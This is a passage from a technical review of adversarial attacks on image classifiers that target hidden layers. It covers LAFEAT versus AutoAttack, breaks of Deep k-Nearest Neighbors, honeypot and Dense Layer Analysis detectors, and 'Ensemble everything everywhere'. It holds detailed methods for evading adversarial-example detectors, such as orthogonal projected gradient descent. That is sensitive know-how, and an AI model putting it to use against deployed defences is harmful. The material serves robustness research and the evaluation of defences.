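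FDA also fooled four networks trained with older adversarial training schemes on at least 99.7% of images, compared with 91% to 99% for the best version of PGD. But two of the four networks have identical entries in all twelve columns of the published table, so one row is probably a copying mistake.

The rank measures favour FDA more clearly. A version of PGD that aims for the least likely class sometimes gave a higher old rank for the new label, but it left the original class near the top. On ResNet-152, the original class fell to rank 90 on average, compared with 380 under FDA. This means that FDA's errors were more severe, not that it caused more of them. Results on the same network also show that larger displacement does not always bring more errors. At 8/255, FDA moved the activations just before the logits much further than cross-entropy PGD did (a cosine distance of 0.81 against 0.49),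 yet at 4/255 it had fooled slightly fewer images.

The extra damage matters when another program reuses the hidden layers. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations on the standard Inception-v3 and fed the perturbed images to Show and Tell, a captioning program built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. Without an attack, its captions scored 103.2 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The score fell to 48.0 under PGD and to 4.9 under FDA, barely above the 2.8 for pure noise.

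### How LAFEAT works

LAFEAT, a 2021 attack, is a more direct test because Yu and colleagues ran it on defended networks and compared it with AutoAttack. Kumari, Singh and colleagues had already proposed a "Latent Attack" on such networks, based on small perturbations of hidden activations, in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019).

In a pilot on seven defences, Yu and colleagues trained an auxiliary classifier on one hidden layer and ran 100 steps of PGD on that classifier's loss alone. The network also misclassified the resulting images, in some cases far more often than images from ordinary PGD. They took this as a sign that hidden features could be fragile even where the output loss looked flat.

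Each auxiliary classifier averages every channel over all positions and passes the averages through a single linear layer, which outputs its own logits $a$. For a layer with 640 channels and ten classes, the classifier has only 6,410 parameters. The attacker trains these classifiers on ordinary training images while keeping the defended network fixed.

The attack then mixes these logits with the network's own, dividing each set by the lead of the correct class:

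$$\tilde z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{z}{\sigma} + \beta\,\frac{a}{\sigma_a}, \qquad \sigma = z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i .$$

The lead $\sigma_a$ is the same quantity for the auxiliary logits. The loss is the cross-entropy of $\tilde z$. A mixing weight $\beta$ of 0 gives a pure output-loss attack and a weight of 1 uses only the hidden layer. (The algorithm printed in the paper attaches $\beta$ to the output instead, while the paper's equations and plots use it as here.)

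Dividing by $\sigma$ is the remedy for rounding described earlier. It fixes the lead of the correct class at 1, so with two classes the other one always has a probability of 0.27. As Yu and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on rounding errors, the attacker has to treat $\sigma$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the lead would stay at 1 however the image changed, and with two classes the gradient would be zero.

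One run at a fixed $\beta$ goes as follows, with $I$ as the number of steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network once to get the output logits $z$ and the auxiliary logits $a$.
3. If $\sigma$ is zero or negative, stop, because the network already misclassifies the image.
4. If $\sigma_a$ is zero or negative, set $\beta$ to 0 for this step.
5. Compute the cross-entropy of $\tilde z$ and the sign of its gradient at every pixel value.
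6. Take a step of size $2\epsilon(1 - i/I)$, where $i$ is the number of steps so far, and clip the result to the budget. This gives a candidate point.
7. Move three quarters of the way from the current image to the candidate, add a quarter of the previous move, and clip again.
8. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Step 4 is the adaptive switch. Once the auxiliary classifier is wrong, the attack targets only the output, because pushing the hidden layer further may only add displacement. The switch is also mathematically necessary, since dividing by a negative lead would reverse the order of the auxiliary logits.

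The step schedule starts with very large steps. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the first step is 16/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, and the last is 0.16/255.

A full attack repeats this run for several values of $\beta$, beginning around 0.5. For each value, the first run seeks any misclassification, and the next nine each target one of the wrong classes. The attack on an image stops as soon as one run succeeds. Six values of $\beta$ and 100 steps per run require at most $6 \times 10 \times 100 = 6{,}000$ forward passes per image. A larger version with ten values and 1,000 steps may need 100,000 passes.

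Yu and colleagues chose the hidden layer by trying each one with $\beta$ set to one half. On most defences, the output of the second-to-last residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) worked best. On one defence, prototype conformity loss, the sixth block from the end worked better.

### Twenty defences, two very different results

Yu and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10. Their PGD baseline takes 100 steps of size 2/255, and the AutoAttack figures come from the AutoAttack project's public list as of November 2020. The table gives robust accuracies for eight defences that cover the range.

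| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, up to 6,000 passes | LAFEAT, up to 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 62.17% | 59.53% | 59.42% | 59.37% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 52.94% |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.29% | 43.27% |
| MMA training | 47.29% | 40.21% | 39.84% | 39.74% |
| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% | 39.77% |
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 35.94% |
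| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 0.21% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image. It represents twelve of the 20 defences. On these twelve, AutoAttack left robust accuracy 1.3 to 8.4 points lower than PGD did, and LAFEAT's 6,000-pass version lowered it by only another 0.06 to 0.16 points. On TRADES, LAFEAT's advantage amounts to ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

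Manifold regularisation instead adds a training penalty meant to make the loss smooth around each input. Under PGD it appears to be one of the best defences in the list, but LAFEAT, which uses hidden layers, reduces its accuracy by a further 77 points, to almost nothing. AutoAttack had already produced 76.3 points of that drop using the logits alone. Across the eight defences in this second group, LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack ranged from 0.22 to 2.26 points, while AutoAttack's lead over PGD ranged from 7 to 76.

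LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 20 defences, and on four CIFAR-100 defences as well, by 0.07 to 0.17 points. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. It shows that AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples, but not that LAFEAT finds them because it uses hidden-layer information.

LAFEAT also did not win by using much more computation. AutoAttack needs up to 8,300 forward passes per image, and the smaller version of LAFEAT needs up to 6,000. Counting only forward passes slightly favours LAFEAT, because each of its steps also needs a backward pass, while Square Attack, which accounts for 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes, needs none. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward one, the worst-case totals are roughly 11,600 passes for AutoAttack and 12,000 for LAFEAT. The 100,000-pass version of LAFEAT gained at most another 0.10 points on any CIFAR-10 defence.

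### What the hidden layer contributed

Yu and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on a network's hidden components and that evaluators should stop treating the network as a single function. However, their attack, LAFEAT, combines the use of a hidden layer with three tactics that don't use hidden layers: the rescaled loss, the shrinking steps and the multiple targets. Yu and colleagues ran all 16 combinations of the four tactics on 14 defences and counted how often each combination beat AutoAttack.

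| Other tactics in use | Wins without the hidden layer | Wins with the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Rescaled loss | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinking steps | 1 | 5 |
| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss, multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking steps, multiple targets | 3 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss, shrinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Adding the hidden layer increased the number of wins by three to five every time. Yu and colleagues also report that, from any starting combination, adding the hidden layer lowered average accuracy more than adding any other tactic, by as much as 18.6 points. This is the paper's best evidence for their conclusion.

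One objection to this evidence is that the attacks using the hidden layer also search over $\beta$, which gives them several more attempts at each image. A fair control would have given the output-only attack the same number of restarts.

The averages also depend heavily on the second group of defences, which makes up half of the 14. On the other seven, the complete LAFEAT lowers accuracy by only 3.4 points more than PGD on average, so the mean drop of 18.6 must come mostly from networks with misleading gradients. Counting wins also gives a different result from the averages, because removing the hidden layer hurts LAFEAT less than removing any of the other tactics. The complete attack has 14 wins. Removing the hidden layer leaves nine, removing the multiple targets leaves eight, and removing either the rescaled loss or the shrinking steps leaves seven.

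The comparison is cleaner on a network that Yu and colleagues trained themselves, using the ordinary adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 47.06% under 100 steps of PGD. LAFEAT lowered this to 41.21% without hidden features and to 41.05% with them. Hidden features therefore accounted for 0.16 points (16 images in 10,000) of the six-point improvement over PGD.

Yu and colleagues trained a second network in which the auxiliary classifiers took part in the adversarial training. Using hidden features in the attack lowered this network's accuracy from 41.50% to 41.26%. They argue that hardening the hidden layers makes the whole network more robust, but the two networks' accuracies differ by less than 0.3 percentage points under every attack, and each network was trained only once.

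The two sets of results are compatible. A loss on a hidden layer can greatly improve a simple attack when the output gradient is misleading, although AutoAttack gets most of the same benefit by using other losses and search methods. The hidden-layer loss helps little when adversarial training has worked as intended, because the output gradient is already reliable.

### Speed of convergence

Yu and colleagues also claim that hidden features make the search faster. They plotted the share of images still classified correctly against the number of iterations for four defences: extra unlabelled data, TRADES, neural level sets and prototype conformity loss. They compared LAFEAT with PGD, run for 1,000 steps, and with Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD on the difference of logits ratio, run with ten restarts of 100 steps. LAFEAT ran without targets, for 100 steps at each of ten values of $\beta$.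 All three attacks therefore had 1,000 steps per image, and LAFEAT often reached a given accuracy in orders of magnitude fewer iterations.

The plot shows that LAFEAT is fast, but not whether its use of a hidden layer is the reason, because there is no curve for LAFEAT without it. LAFEAT also uses a rescaled loss and coarse opening steps, both of which should speed up the early part of a search.

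The auxiliary classifiers add at most 0.008% to the computation in each step, but the iteration counts leave out the one-time computation needed to train them. A single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes more than eight times as many forward passes as the 6,000-pass attack needs, at most, for one image. Someone testing a defence on 10,000 images can ignore the training, but for an attacker with one image to alter, it could easily take more computation than the search itself.

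### Stronger output losses after 2021

Later work on white-box attacks found much of LAFEAT's strength and speed without hidden layers. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use a margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$\max_{i\neq y} p_i - p_y .$$

Its gradient is a weighted combination of two cross-entropy gradients. One pushes the image away from the correct class, weighted by that class's probability $p_y$, and the other pulls it towards the strongest wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. The balance therefore shifts as the attack gets closer to causing an error.

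The Probability Margin Attack uses only one of the margin's two terms for its first 25 steps, then the full margin. Like LAFEAT, it starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and shrinks it towards zero.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on every model, in about 3% of the running time. With a targeted version of the self-adjusting PGD added, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

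These margins over AutoAttack are about the same size as LAFEAT's on ordinary adversarially trained models. Xie and colleagues also added 16 more output-based attacks to their own for the ten CIFAR-10 models. The full set beat AutoAttack by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine models and by 0.99 on the tenth. Almost any extra search should therefore beat AutoAttack slightly, whether or not it uses hidden layers. This is only an indirect test, because the models are newer than LAFEAT's and Xie and colleagues cite LAFEAT without including it in their main comparisons.

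It also provides little information about defences such as manifold regularisation. Models near the top of RobustBench have already held up against AutoAttack, so they are less likely to have badly misleading gradients. The probability margin does not solve the problem of extreme logits, because its gradient also vanishes when $p_y$ rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0.

LAFEAT's first author, Yu, turned to the output for that problem, and the rescaled loss that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses no auxiliary classifiers. They credit LAFEAT with outperforming ensembles of attacks, but object that such methods need heavy computation and don't explain why plain PGD overestimates robustness.

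Output-loss PGD also remains the common point of reference. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) describes it as the standard attack for per-pixel budgets.

Researchers still use hidden-layer losses, but to attack models other than the known one. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains a network to generate perturbations using a loss on a hidden layer of a known classifier, and chooses the layer by how well the attack transfers to unseen classifiers. An additional loss term, meant to make the generator less dependent on the known classifier, improved the attack on unseen models by up to 7.2% but slightly weakened it on the known classifier.

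## Attacks on defences that rely on hidden layers

In LAFEAT, the attacker trains classifiers on hidden layers. Some defences also use hidden-layer activations, either to choose a class or to reject suspicious images. An attack on the network's output alone doesn't test that part of the defence. Several such defences looked strong in their inventors' own tests but failed when other researchers included the hidden activations in the attack's objective.

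These failures do not show that hidden-layer objectives help against networks that decide from their logits alone. In these defences the hidden activations feed directly into the final decision, so any attack on that decision has to target them, whereas an attacker facing an ordinary classifier can choose whether to set a goal for a hidden layer. A successful re-test shows only that a defence fails at a given perturbation budget.

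### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced a network's usual prediction with a vote among its training images. The defender first runs every training image through the network and records its activations. A new image then goes through these steps:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training images with the most similar activations.
2. For each class, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label.
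3. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set of about 750 other images and their correct labels. The class's score is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high.
4. Predict the class with the highest score. This score is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers there are 300 neighbours. Suppose 60 of them are not sixes, and 30 of the 750 calibration images had at least 60 neighbours from a class other than their own. The class "six" then scores 30/750, or 0.04. If no other class scores higher, the system predicts a six with a credibility of 0.04, low enough for a cautious user to reject the image.

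Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an adversarial image starts close to its true class and moves towards the wrong one as it passes through the layers, so the early layers should reveal it. Their results with ordinary attacks were mixed. On MNIST, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the perturbation needed for misclassification lowered the plain network's accuracy to 0.7% but left the vote's accuracy at 94.4%. A basic iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start, lowered the vote's accuracy to 16.8% at a budget of 0.25, although most of the wrong predictions had low credibility.

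Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attacker who knows about the vote, using the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues on the first layer. For each image, the guide was the image from another class with the closest first-layer activation. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of inputs from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at 0.1. They noted that the successful images looked ambiguous or showed the wrong digit, and suspected that an attacker had to change an image's meaning to win the vote.

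The MNIST result should have cast doubt on the attack, because the basic iterative attack, which ignored the neighbours, had caused errors on 83.2% of images at a smaller budget.

### Attacking the vote itself

Matching a guide image at the first layer is too strict, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours with the wrong label. It is also too indirect, because the match may not last through the later layers. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, therefore attacked an approximation of the vote at every layer.

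The vote itself has no useful gradient, because a training image either is among the 75 nearest or is not. They replaced this sharp cutoff with a smooth one. For 75 training images $x_i$ from one wrong class, the attack minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_j \sigma\big(\|h_j(x_i) - h_j(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_j\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}} .$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the typical distance at layer $j$ from a training image to its 75th neighbour. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when $x_i$ lies well outside that distance and close to 0 when it lies well inside. The attacker gains by bringing another training image within that distance but gains little by moving closer to one already within it.

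On a reimplementation of the defence for MNIST, this attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% at a perturbation budget of 0.2, compared with 88.91% for the feature-matching attack. At a budget of 0.3, it reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations usually spread over the whole image without visibly changing the digit. In Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated example, most first-layer neighbours still had the correct label, but nearly all the last-layer neighbours had the wrong one. A wrong label could therefore win the vote across layers even when most neighbours in the early layers had the correct label.

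The gap between 17.44% and 88.91% probably overstates what the better objective contributed, because feature matching was a weak baseline. Papernot and McDaniel's basic iterative attack had already reached 16.8% at 0.25. The implementations and budgets differ, but an ordinary output-loss attack would likely have come much closer to the better objective's result than feature matching did.

Credibility was harder to defeat. Most of the adversarial images scored below 0.1, but rejecting every image below that level reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. This threshold still accepted 28% of the adversarial images at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, although the attack was not designed to raise their credibility.

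Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack by updating the distance threshold and the chosen training images during the search, pushing the image away from neighbours of its own class, and trying nearby images of other classes as starting points. They then searched for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that fools each of three neighbour-based defences. The table gives the average size of these perturbations over 100 MNIST images, so a higher number means a more robust system.

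| System | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at the last hidden layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours in a compressed mix of layers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Two of the three defences made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but none matched adversarial training alone. Adding neighbours to the adversarially trained network appeared to weaken it. That comparison is inexact because the plain networks were attacked with a different method, Carlini and Wagner's, and neither attack is certain to find the smallest perturbation.

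The defence did better when the attacker also had to make the wrong answer credible. When every neighbour had to come from the target class, the average perturbation rose from 1.75 to 4.03. These perturbations were clearly visible and contained features of the other digit. This partly supports Papernot and McDaniel's suspicion, at least for high-credibility errors on MNIST, though Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might overturn this result.

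### Deep Latent Defence

*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) combines a neighbour check with adversarial training. Small encoder networks compress the activations of the first few hidden layers to 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN. The defender trains the encoders to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. The system rejects an image when too many of its ten nearest neighbours in these compressed spaces belong to a different class from the one the network predicts.

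Zizzo and colleagues also designed an attack on the encoders. Once an image fools the network, the attacker computes the centroid, or average position, of the wrong class in each compressed space and pulls the image towards it. With $e_i$ for encoder $i$ and $c_i$ for the centroid, the attack raises

$$\alpha_1 L(x',y) - \alpha_2 \sum_i \|e_i(x') - c_i\|_2 .$$

They counted an attacked image as handled if the network classified it correctly or the detector rejected it. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN.

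| Dataset and attack | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% |
| MNIST, centroid attack | 92.65% | 95.62% |
| SVHN, plain PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% |
| SVHN, centroid attack | 28.89% | 51.32% |

On SVHN, the detector added 57 points against plain PGD but only 22 against the centroid attack. It also rejected 10% of clean SVHN images, although the network would have misclassified some of those anyway. The centroid attack was slightly worse than PGD at fooling the network, so its advantage came entirely from avoiding detection.

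The remaining 51.32% is only an upper limit on robustness. The attack aims for a centroid, a single fixed target like the guide image in feature matching, whereas the detector only checks the labels of ten neighbours. Zizzo and colleagues also used the same weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for every image. An objective that approximates the neighbour check, as Sitawarin and Wagner's does for the vote, might well be more effective.

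### Honeypots and activation signatures

Choosing one weight for two goals was also the difficulty with the honeypot defence of Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The defender deliberately trains a weakness into the network: adding a particular pattern $\Delta$ to an image reliably causes a misclassification. Ordinary attacks tend to find this weakness, and the images they produce have hidden activations similar to those of images containing $\Delta$. The average activation of such images, $\phi$, serves as a signature. The system rejects any input whose hidden activation has too high a cosine similarity to it:

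$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x),\phi) = \frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|} > \tau .$$

Shan and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The defence scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against adaptive attacks, even when the adaptive attacks had a perturbation budget 6.3 times larger.

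In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first tried a simple objective at 8/255, cross-entropy minus eight times the similarity to the signature. This lowered the AUC to 0.46. A weight of five was too low and ten was too high. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of objective without success, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed.

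A fixed weight can waste the budget. The attack may keep hiding an image that the network still classifies correctly, or keep raising the loss on an image that already fools the network but is easy to detect. Carlini's second attack pursues one goal at a time. If the network misclassifies the image, the next step lowers its similarity to the signature. Otherwise the step raises the cross-entropy, after removing the part of the gradient that would affect detection:

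$$g = g_x - \frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d ,$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy and $g_d$ that of the similarity. For very small steps, moving along $g$ leaves the similarity unchanged. (The formula printed in the paper divides by $\|g_x\|\|g_d\|$, which achieves this only if the two gradients have the same length or are already at right angles.) The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning that adversarial images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones.

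Keeping the signature secret would not have helped much, because an attacker can estimate it by averaging the hidden activations of ordinary adversarial images. The defence works by making those activations resemble the signature.

Carlini broke only the baseline version. Shan and colleagues then added randomness and further layers, and Carlini left open whether the new version would withstand attack. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attacks a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when comparing activations. With perturbations limited to 8/255 and the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, every targeted attack succeeded. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, 92% succeeded, compared with 63% for a variant that alternated between fooling the classifier and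 evading the detector without removing the conflicting part of the gradient. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the same method on Dense Layer Analysis, a defence that trains a second classifier to detect adversarial images from the hidden activations of the first. Its inventors had reported that the detector was at least 73.9% accurate against each attack they tried. Under the new attack, the protected classifier made no correct predictions and the detector did worse than chance.

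The alternating method works for any two goals with usable gradients, whether or not they involve hidden layers, and Bryniarski and colleagues also used it against other kinds of detectors. Carlini concluded from the honeypot result that breaking a defence with gradient descent on a well-chosen loss mainly shows that one particular idea does not work.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more ambitious defence uses hidden layers directly to predict the class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from an experiment on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then computed adversarial images against the last layer's classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and checked what the other classifiers predicted.

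Most of the classifiers on earlier layers still gave the correct answer, such as "dog" when the attack made the last layer output "car". The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next attacked each layer's classifier in turn and measured accuracy at every layer. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer for the examples they plotted, but the errors were mostly confined to nearby layers, whether the attacked layer was early, middle or late. Attacks on early layers, for example, left middle and late layers largely unaffected. The researchers concluded that an ensemble of these classifiers would force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

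Averaging the layers' logits would make the ensemble vulnerable to a single extreme vote, so they designed another rule, CrossMax:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score among the layers, and predict the class with the best result. For an ensemble of equally good networks, take the median instead.

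Suppose three classifiers give logits for cat and dog of (5, 3), (4, 1) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled only the third. The averages are 3 for cat and 8 for dog, so averaging wrongly picks dog. After step 1 the scores are (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). Step 2 changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already zero. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the median correctly picks cat.

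The full defence also replaces the input image with a stack of noisy, slightly shifted copies at four resolutions, and fine-tunes the network to classify the stack. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution network alone kept 41% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Adding the ensemble of layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such ensembles raised it to 72%. The combined system kept 48% on CIFAR-100, above the best RobustBench entry at the time, without adversarial training.

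The results also looked credible because attacks with a large budget produced images that people could recognise as the target class, as often happens with robust models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for gradient masking by replacing the third step of CrossMax with an average. This lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-100 from 58% to 39%, and they took the lack of a collapse as a sign that CrossMax was not masking gradients. But they attacked each version directly and did not try images computed on the averaged version against CrossMax, a test that turned out to be decisive.

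### Removing CrossMax to attack it

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two warning signs. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, mostly caused by the defence's randomness. Also, when they rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

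CrossMax caused a separate problem. Its output for a class depends on a few selected scores, and the selection can change with every step, so the gradient is a poor guide to what would fool the whole ensemble. Zhang and colleagues dealt with both problems as follows:

1. Replace CrossMax by the mean of the layers' logits, which gives every layer a steady influence on the gradient.
2. At each step, average the gradient over many random versions of the input processing.
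3. Run PGD on this modified model.
4. Test the resulting images on the original defence, with CrossMax and the randomness restored.

They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each row in the first group below adds something to the previous row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
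| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on the mean version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + margin loss and a longer search | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate attack with self-adjusting steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Better of the two attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the claimed robustness disappeared in the re-test. The drops of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100 are far too large to be noise, but exactly how much robustness remains is uncertain because the re-test used only 100 images per dataset and results varied by about two points between runs. The re-test did not cover the adversarially trained versions or the combined systems behind the headline figures, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

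Switching to the mean version accounted for 21 points of the drop on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Both versions already use the classifiers on the hidden layers, so the improvement came from a better way of combining those classifiers and doesn't measure what hidden layers add to an attack. Plain PGD had also beaten AutoAttack simply by taking more steps, which probably helped it cope with the randomness.

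The success of the attack also shows why errors confined to one layer do not guarantee a robust ensemble. An attack on one layer is not optimised to fool the others. If the attacker includes many layers in the objective, a perturbation of the same size can often fool enough of them at once to defeat the ensemble.

The first version of this re-test also contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change after $k$ stages could reach $k \times 8/255$. The actual perturbations were 80/255, ten times the permitted size, which allows an attacker to change each pixel value by almost a third of its range. Those results were therefore invalid as a test at 8/255.

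Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it in 2025 and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. For the new PGD attack, they saved the adversarial images to disk and used an independent program to check them against the original images and the defence. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

### Do errors stay near the attacked layer?

The layer-by-layer experiment seems to contradict LAFEAT's pilot study, in which attacks on one hidden layer's auxiliary classifier often fooled the network's output too.

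The studies' findings conflict only on attacks on earlier layers. For attacks on the output, the findings largely agree that the earlier layers still compute much of what they did for the clean image. Sabour and colleagues' neuron counts in CaffeNet also suggested this.

Part of the conflict may come from which layers were attacked. In seven defended networks, Yu and colleagues attacked no earlier than the seventh residual block from the end, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked layers as early as the first ones in a much deeper network. But Yu and colleagues also attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an undefended 32-layer network, about halfway through. The disturbance grew in the deeper layers, and the network's final answers were wrong. They used only CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and reported no success rate, but the result suggests that errors can carry through without a late-layer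 attack or a flawed defence.

The networks were also trained differently. Yu and colleagues attacked networks whose layers were all trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-152 in the layer experiment was trained on ImageNet, and only the linear classifiers added to it were trained on CIFAR-10. Its layers might therefore depend on one another less when classifying CIFAR-10 images, though neither study tested this.

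The type of auxiliary classifier could matter even more. Yu and colleagues' classifiers use only channel averages, so their attack had to shift whole channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave every activation at every position its own weights. At ResNet-152's standard input size, the first convolution produces 802,816 activations, so a ten-class linear classifier on them would have about eight million weights. Many tiny changes can add up to a large change in such a classifier's output, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for weighted sums, while barely affecting the rest of the network.

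The experiment gives some support to this explanation. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so if they still recognise a dog after an attack on an early layer, that layer must still carry enough information to identify the dog, unless a shortcut bypasses it. The attack fooled the added classifier without destroying the information that the network itself uses. Feature matching, which has to move the whole activation towards another image's, changed the final label every time in Sabour and colleagues' tests.

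The choice of network may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much. Training both kinds of classifier on the same layers of both networks would separate the effect of the network from that of the classifier.

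## Transfer experiments that push the activations of a whole layer

Researchers who use hidden layers to improve transfer usually attribute poor transfer to overfitting. They argue that an output-loss attack keeps adjusting the image until it exploits details of the source model's last layers that no other model shares. They recommend disturbing middle-layer features instead, because many models share them.

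### The shared-features hypothesis

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) suppose in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* that networks learn similar simple features in their early layers and diverge from some layer onwards. If so, the best layer to attack is the latest one whose features still exist in other models.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, assume that different networks share features and arrange the classes in similar positions relative to one another. A targeted attack needs the second assumption because otherwise a perturbation that moves a dog image's activations towards an aeroplane's in the source model could move them towards a frog's in the target model.

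The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly indirect. If an attack on a middle layer transfers better than an attack on the output, the result fits the hypothesis but may have another cause.

### Moving towards an image of another class

The Activation Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues makes the activation of the attacked image at one layer as similar as possible to that of a target image $x_t$:

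$$\min_{\delta}\ \|h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x_t)\|_2 .$$

Sabour and colleagues had used almost the same objective, but their images transferred poorly as targeted attacks. Inkawhich et al. replaced the slow optimiser with ten gradient-sign steps and added momentum, so each step follows the sign of a running total of the gradients. For each image they attacked, they picked a target class at random, then searched a small library for the image of that class whose activation was furthest from that of the attacked image.

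The adversarial examples were computed on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 and tested on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.07 (about 18/255). The baseline, which had won a 2017 competition, was the same momentum attack with a targeted output loss.

| Source model and dataset | Errors, output loss | Errors, Activation Attack | Targeted success, output loss | Targeted success, Activation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
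| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.12% | 91.49% | 42.53% | 75.13% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 76.19% | 80.81% | 37.72% | 55.64% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.75% | 80.58% | 2.25% | 2.57% |

On CIFAR-10 the attack's targeted success rate was much higher than the baseline's. On ImageNet the attack caused many more errors than the baseline but almost never produced the chosen class. The error rates also overstate its advantage, because the baseline was also targeted. An untargeted output-loss attack would have been the proper comparison for errors.

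Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to poorly separated classes. No layer they examined in that DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, so moving activations towards those of one image from a class need not lead into a region where most images belong to that class.

### Modelling the class instead of one image

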